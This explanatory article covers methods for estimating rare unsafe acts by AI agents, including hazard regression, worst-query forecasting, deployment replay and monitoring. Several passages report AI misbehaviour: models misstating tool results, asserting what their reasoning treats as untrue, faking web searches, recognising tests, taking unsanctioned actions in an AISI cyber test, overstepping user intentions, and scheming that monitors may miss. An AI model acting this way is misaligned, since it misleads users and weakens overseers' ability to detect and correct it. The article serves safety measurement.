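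There is much less evidence on how the rate of unsafe acts changes from step to step. The step-by-step records that Bouke found come from evaluations whose stated turn limits are far too low to show whether the hazard doubles between step 100 and step 5,000. The success curves don't measure this either, because an attempt that METR scores as a success may contain an unsafe act, and most failed attempts probably contain none.

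*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* let agents claim a reward early or wait, and recorded the step at which each agent gave in. Of 84,540 runs, 17.6% ended in an early claim. If the reported initial claim rate of 6.2% refers to the first step, the hazard averaged about 0.7% over the other 19 steps, or a ninth of its starting value. The agents' stated reasons also changed. Of the claims made early in a run, 43% expressed impulse or craving, compared with 16% of those made late in a run, while the share that mentioned fatigue rose to 20%. But claiming a reward early in a game does no harm, and the runs lasted at most 20 steps. Some of the eight models also gave in early much more often than others, so at least part of the decline could come from pooling them.

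### Testing for drift

The study analysed its runs with discrete-time hazard regression, which also suits unsafe acts. The tester makes a table with one row for every step of every run, up to the step at which the run failed, finished or reached its limit. Each row records whether the run failed at that step. A censored run therefore counts for the steps it survived and no others. She then fits an equation for the hazard h at step t:

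log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failing at that step. The term α_t has its own value for each step, so the hazard can rise, fall or do both. The x's are features of the run, such as its model and harness, and the β's measure their effects. When failures are rare, adding 0.69 to the right side doubles the hazard.

With rare failures, a separate term for every step would leave most steps without any data, so the tester would group them. Suppose she has the following record:

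| Steps | Steps observed | Failures | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 90,000 | 45 | 0.5 |
| 101–200 | 60,000 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 201–300 | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 |

The number of failures falls from the first group to the last, but only because fewer runs get that far. The hazard in the last group is twice the hazard in the first. If failures are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 1.3 to 3.2.

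She still has to check which runs reached step 201. If hard tasks take more steps, the late rows will come mostly from hard tasks, and the hazard will seem to rise even if it is constant within each task. This is the reverse of the two-group example, where the hard tasks dropped out early and the hazard seemed to fall. If the agent has attempted each task many times, she can give each task its own term in the equation and compare early and late steps of the same task. Runs of the same task also tend to fail together, so she should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole tasks, as Zhao did with families of related tasks.

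She could add the number of earlier errors in the run as another x to see whether runs with more errors are more likely to fail at the next step. But the step terms would then no longer show the whole drift, because the error count would account for part of any increase. She needs the equation without the error count to predict failures in long runs, and the one with it to investigate why they happen.

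An unsafe act needs its own equation, in which giving up on a task ends the exposure just as finishing it does.

Regression cannot detect a change in the failure rate if the record contains no failures. If an evaluator observes equally many early and late steps, and the failure rate in the late steps is twice as high, she needs about 58 failures to detect the difference with 95% confidence and 80% power. For an agent that averages one failure per million steps, that takes about 58 million steps, or about 19 times the 3 million failure-free steps that would support an upper bound of one failure per million.

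## How can rare failures of deployed agents be estimated?

A thousand deployed agents working at the pace of the one that renamed its account would take 58 million steps in about nine days. Nobody tests an agent for that many steps before releasing it, so a failure too rare to show up in testing could appear within weeks of release. Researchers estimate such failures by extrapolating from milder signs of trouble, sampling improbable outputs directly, replaying recorded use, or counting failures in the field.

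### Forecasting the worst query

A developer typically tests a chat model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the released model may receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from those test queries how bad the worst query after release would be. Most of the team worked at the AI developer Anthropic.

A model can give different answers to the same query, so it may refuse a harmful request in every answer the tester reads and still comply once in 10,000 answers. Jones and colleagues call the probability that it complies the query's elicitation probability. Like time to collision in the study of near misses, it measures how close a query came to causing a failure even when none occurred.

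The tester measures the elicitation probability of every query in her test set, takes the ten highest, and fits a curve to them. Extreme value theory suggests this form:

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and C and k come from the fit. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n increases tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third for each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the few points used in the fit. If the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall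 to 0.6%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most tests they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling.

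The forecast for the worst query came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average it missed by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk, which gives the developer false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

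In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether any contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no standing instructions in the test set had led the model to prefer the bad option.

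The largest forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, so a forecast for billions of queries extends the curve much further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real users change what they ask, and people who want harmful answers adapt to the model.

### From queries to runs

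The elicitation probability of a run would be the chance that an agent commits an unsafe act when it starts a given task in a given environment. Measuring it takes much more computation than measuring the elicitation probability of a query. Sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries takes a million answers, but sampling 100 runs of 1,000 steps for each of 10,000 tasks takes a billion steps. Calculating the probability of one particular answer, which is a shortcut for queries, doesn't work for runs because tools respond between the agent's steps and many different sequences of actions can end in the same harm.

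A tester could instead treat the context at each step as a query and estimate the chance that the next action is unsafe. One run of 1,000 steps then supplies 1,000 queries, but they are nearly identical. The ten highest scores could all come from a single run that had gone wrong, and the fitted curve would describe only that run. The tester can avoid this by keeping only the highest-scoring context from each run, so that n is the number of runs.

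Knowing the exact error rate of every step is not enough to calculate the failure rate of a run, because errors at different steps may be correlated. Suppose an agent errs at each of two steps 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes both steps correctly 81% of the time. If the errors always occur in the same runs, the figure is 90%, and if they never occur in the same run, it is 80%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this point formally and find that step errors were correlated in real runs by four models.

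They also checked whether an agent's stated confidence could replace repeated sampling. In runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps hid the agents' overconfidence late in a run.

### Estimating very improbable outputs

Jones and colleagues forecast when a kind of failure will first appear. Other researchers estimate the probability of one specified output, even when it is too rare to turn up in a sample. An early study was Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They defined failure as the model producing a chosen token when given random text from a known distribution, and they used only tokens too rare for ordinary sampling within their budget.

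One approach is importance sampling of the inputs. Another is to record the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them, and calculate how often the target token would score highest. Importance sampling needs inputs that trigger the target token. The second approach does not, but it depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far beyond the observed data.

Later work has moved towards realistic failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) kept the query fixed and changed how the answers were sampled. For most queries in a set of harmful requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. This check cannot confirm the smallest estimates, because a harmful answer that occurs once in a million samples would almost certainly be missing from the 10,000.

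Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a relative of multilevel splitting. They generate many answers at once, pause at intervals, and use more of the remaining budget on the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They judge this from the model's internal state, so testers without access to it could not use the method as described. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that does not need this access and estimates how often prompts from an explicit distribution cause a behaviour.

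All of these probabilities depend on where the inputs come from. A failure that occurs once in a billion random texts may occur once in 10,000 requests from real users, or never. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. To estimate the failure rate, a tester who finds a prompt that breaks the model also has to know how often users write similar prompts.

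### Replaying recorded conversations

Records of real use supply the missing frequencies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that contain it. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

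The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The team made these forecasts after the release but before looking at the actual rates.

| Misbehaviour | Rate of the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
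| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, though the worst was too low by a factor of 21. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of harmful content changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with 7 for a standard test set of difficult prompts.

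Assuming that the new model would have the old model's rates worked about as well overall as the replays, because many rates barely changed. The replays did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The replays also did better than the difficult prompts, but the team corrected that analysis after seeing the results and does not treat it as confirmation.

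To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The resulting rates should have matched the real ones, but most of the largest errors still appeared because the replay software differed from the real service. Using conversations recorded with an older model added less error. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

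Replays are harder for a model to tell from real use than written tests are. When the researchers asked a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so conventional tests can break the assumption that test exposure resembles later use.

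Even large samples of conversations can miss rare failures. After the release of GPT-5.4, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their search would find any kind that occurred at least ten times, and calculated that it could have missed kinds rarer than about one in 35,000 replies. In a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a kind just below that rate could occur almost 3,000 times daily. Replaying a million conversations would have only a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

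Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. OpenAI's LASER tool finds such conversations by combining simple classifiers with reasoning models. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as suspicious, and these contain 90% of the cases of a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Replaying 100,000 suspicious conversations would then produce about nine failures, while 100,000 random ones would probably produce none. But the failure rate in the other 99% of conversations also needs an upper bound. Replaying a million of them without a failure would still be consistent with almost three failures per million, about three times the true rate for all conversations. The overall upper bound therefore depends mostly on the conversations that look harmless.

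### Replaying agents from the middle of a run

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next action may read a file, call a service or change a database. Testers cannot let an unreleased agent act on live systems, since it might cause the harm they want to measure. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 recorded runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only copies of network services.

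They then showed an AI judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same run. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the additional information. The second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulation looks realistic to that judge. The published comparison with rates after release covers chats, not Codex.

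OpenAI has since used such a simulation in its GPT-6 Astra system card. Over more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This ratio is easier to trust than either model's absolute rate, because simulator errors that affect both models equally cancel out.

Simulated tools are also useful for much smaller tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that developers at the digital bank Nubank run batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes. The paper presents this as a way to catch broken candidates, not as a copy of real use. A batch of 100 with no failures gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, so the screening cannot measure rare failures.

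Testers can also use replay to observe late steps that short tests never reach. A tester who has saved the state of a recorded run at step 4,000, including its context and files, can observe the next 100 steps without rerunning the first 4,000. She can also restart from that state many times, which allows multilevel splitting if she has some measure of how close the agent is to an unsafe act.

The saved states come from runs by an older version that were still going at step 4,000. They contain the older version's mistakes and choices, and a newer agent might have finished by then or taken a different route. In chats, this mismatch threw estimates off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The error could be larger for agents, because a context at step 4,000 consists mostly of the older agent's work. The tester can check for this by running the new version from the start on some of the same tasks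 and comparing the failure rates at the steps both tests cover.

### Human interventions in agent runs

Users interrupt agents much as test drivers take over from an autonomous car. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. In these figures, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a turn can contain many steps.

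| Measure | Earlier or newer users | Later or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | 9% |
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new ones because they approve fewer actions in advance and step in when they see something they dislike, not because the agent works worse for them. The fall in interventions by Anthropic's staff seems more likely to reflect a better agent, since its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. But staff may also have come to trust the agent more, in which case they would intervene less even if it made as many mistakes as before.

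The reasons for interrupting an agent also resemble those for disengagements. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Unsafe acts would be a tiny part of such a count, and an agent that does something unsafe quickly and quietly may finish before anybody interrupts it.

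The number of blocked actions depends on an agent's permissions. If a company gives one copy of an agent access to a single folder and another copy access to everything, the first will have more blocked actions, but the second will do more harm.

Automatic monitoring covers more runs than people can watch. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs in about five months. It raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the agents, and no alerts at the highest level. If the total was 20 million runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one highest-level case in 7 million runs. But the highest level is for behaviour such as coherent scheming, which an agent would try to hide, so the monitor may miss cases. If it caught only one in ten, the bound would rise to about one in 700,000.

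Usage data can at least give a better measure of exposure. In a random sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic's model classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that share, 3 million tool calls without a failure include only about 24,000 irreversible ones, so the upper bound on their failure rate is one in 8,000. Anthropic could not link the calls into whole runs, so the sample cannot show whether irreversible actions or failures come late in a run.

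### Ten runs out of 122

The clustered actions in AISI's July 2026 cyber security test, reported in August, allow a direct estimate of a failure rate per run. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs for the two models involved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten affected runs. The 95% intervals below are exact intervals that treat runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
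|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall 8% mixes models with very different rates, so it would have been different if AISI had run Mythos 5 more or less often. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used material that an earlier agent had left online, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs were equivalent to only about 40 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would widen to roughly 3% to 21%.

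These rates come from runs in which the agents had open internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber security filters. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

AISI's summary gives no step counts, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per step. The 19 actions would amount to 1.6 per 1,000 steps if the runs averaged 100 steps, but only 0.016 per 1,000 if they averaged 10,000. Readers also cannot tell whether the hazard rose as the agents kept failing at the task, or predict what share of runs would be affected under a different step limit.

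A reader would also need to know which runs were still going when AISI ended the test. AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the security alert, so any unfinished runs were censored. A table listing each run's number of steps, the step of its first unsanctioned action and the reason it ended would be enough to calculate all of this.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its coding agent takes an unauthorised irreversible action in at most one in 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each. A run fails at the first action that the user has not authorised and nobody can undo. The developer records blocked attempts separately. Before the test starts, it fixes the definition of failure, the number of runs and the number of failures it will allow.

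The claim is stated per run, but the developer needs to know how much exposure it has at each stage of a run. It can divide the steps into three bands, split at steps 100 and 500. In this example, 30% of ordinary runs go beyond step 100 and 5% go beyond step 500. For simplicity, the example assumes that every run that enters a band completes it.

| Steps | Passes through the band in 3,000 ordinary runs | Upper bound for the band if none fails | Further passes needed to reach 3,000 |
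|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 101–500 | 900 | 0.3% | 2,100 |
| 501–2,000 | 150 | 2% | 2,850 |

If none of the 3,000 ordinary runs fails, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 for ordinary runs. For runs of 2,000 steps, however, the upper bound is 2%, because all of the risk could lie in the last band, which has had only 150 passes. After any test without failures, the bound for a full-length run is 3 divided by the number of passes through the band with the fewest.

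The developer would need 60,000 ordinary runs, or almost 18 million steps, to get 3,000 passes through the last band. Starting the additional passes from saved states cuts the total to 6 million steps, because it skips the early steps of runs that would have ended before reaching the last band.

Each further pass should start from a different recorded run. Only 150 of the 3,000 ordinary runs went beyond step 500, so the developer has to take the other 2,850 starting states from an archive of about 57,000 runs by customers or staff. Restarting the same 150 states 19 times each would also give 2,850 passes, but passes from the same state would tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the 2,850 passes would give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

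The developer also has to measure its detector's detection rate, which it can do by planting 100 known violations in copies of the logs and counting how many the detector finds. If the detector finds 90, its true detection rate is at least 84% with 95% confidence, and the developer needs about 3,600 passes through each band instead of 3,000. Since the bound on the detection rate and the bound on the failure rate could each be wrong, the final claim holds with at least 90% confidence, and the developer would need stricter bounds to restore 95%. The planted violations should include some that the agent disguises or leaves out of its final report, because testing only on obvious ones will overestimate the detection rate.

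A developer can check the simulator on a more common event, such as the agent misstating what a tool returned. The developer replays the current version from its own recorded states and compares the event's rate in the replay with its rate in the records. If the replay gives half the real rate, the developer has reason to doubt a replay that shows no rare failures, though agreement on common events does not prove that the simulator is right about rare ones.

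A new model version resets the count of clean passes nearly to zero. Evidence from the old version helps only as far as the developer can be confident that the new one is no worse, and recent releases give little reason for confidence. GPT-5.4 misstated tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, that model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intentions in coding tasks. Changing the harness or its permissions can also reset the count, even if the model stays the same.

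The developer can reuse the planted violations and the archive for the next version, but should add newer runs to the archive as customers' use changes. It should also measure the detector again, because a new version may word its reports differently. The test is far easier to repeat for an agent than for a car. At the pace of the agent that renamed its account, 1,000 agents would complete the 7.2 million steps in about 27 hours. Testing a claim of one failure in a million runs would take them about three years.
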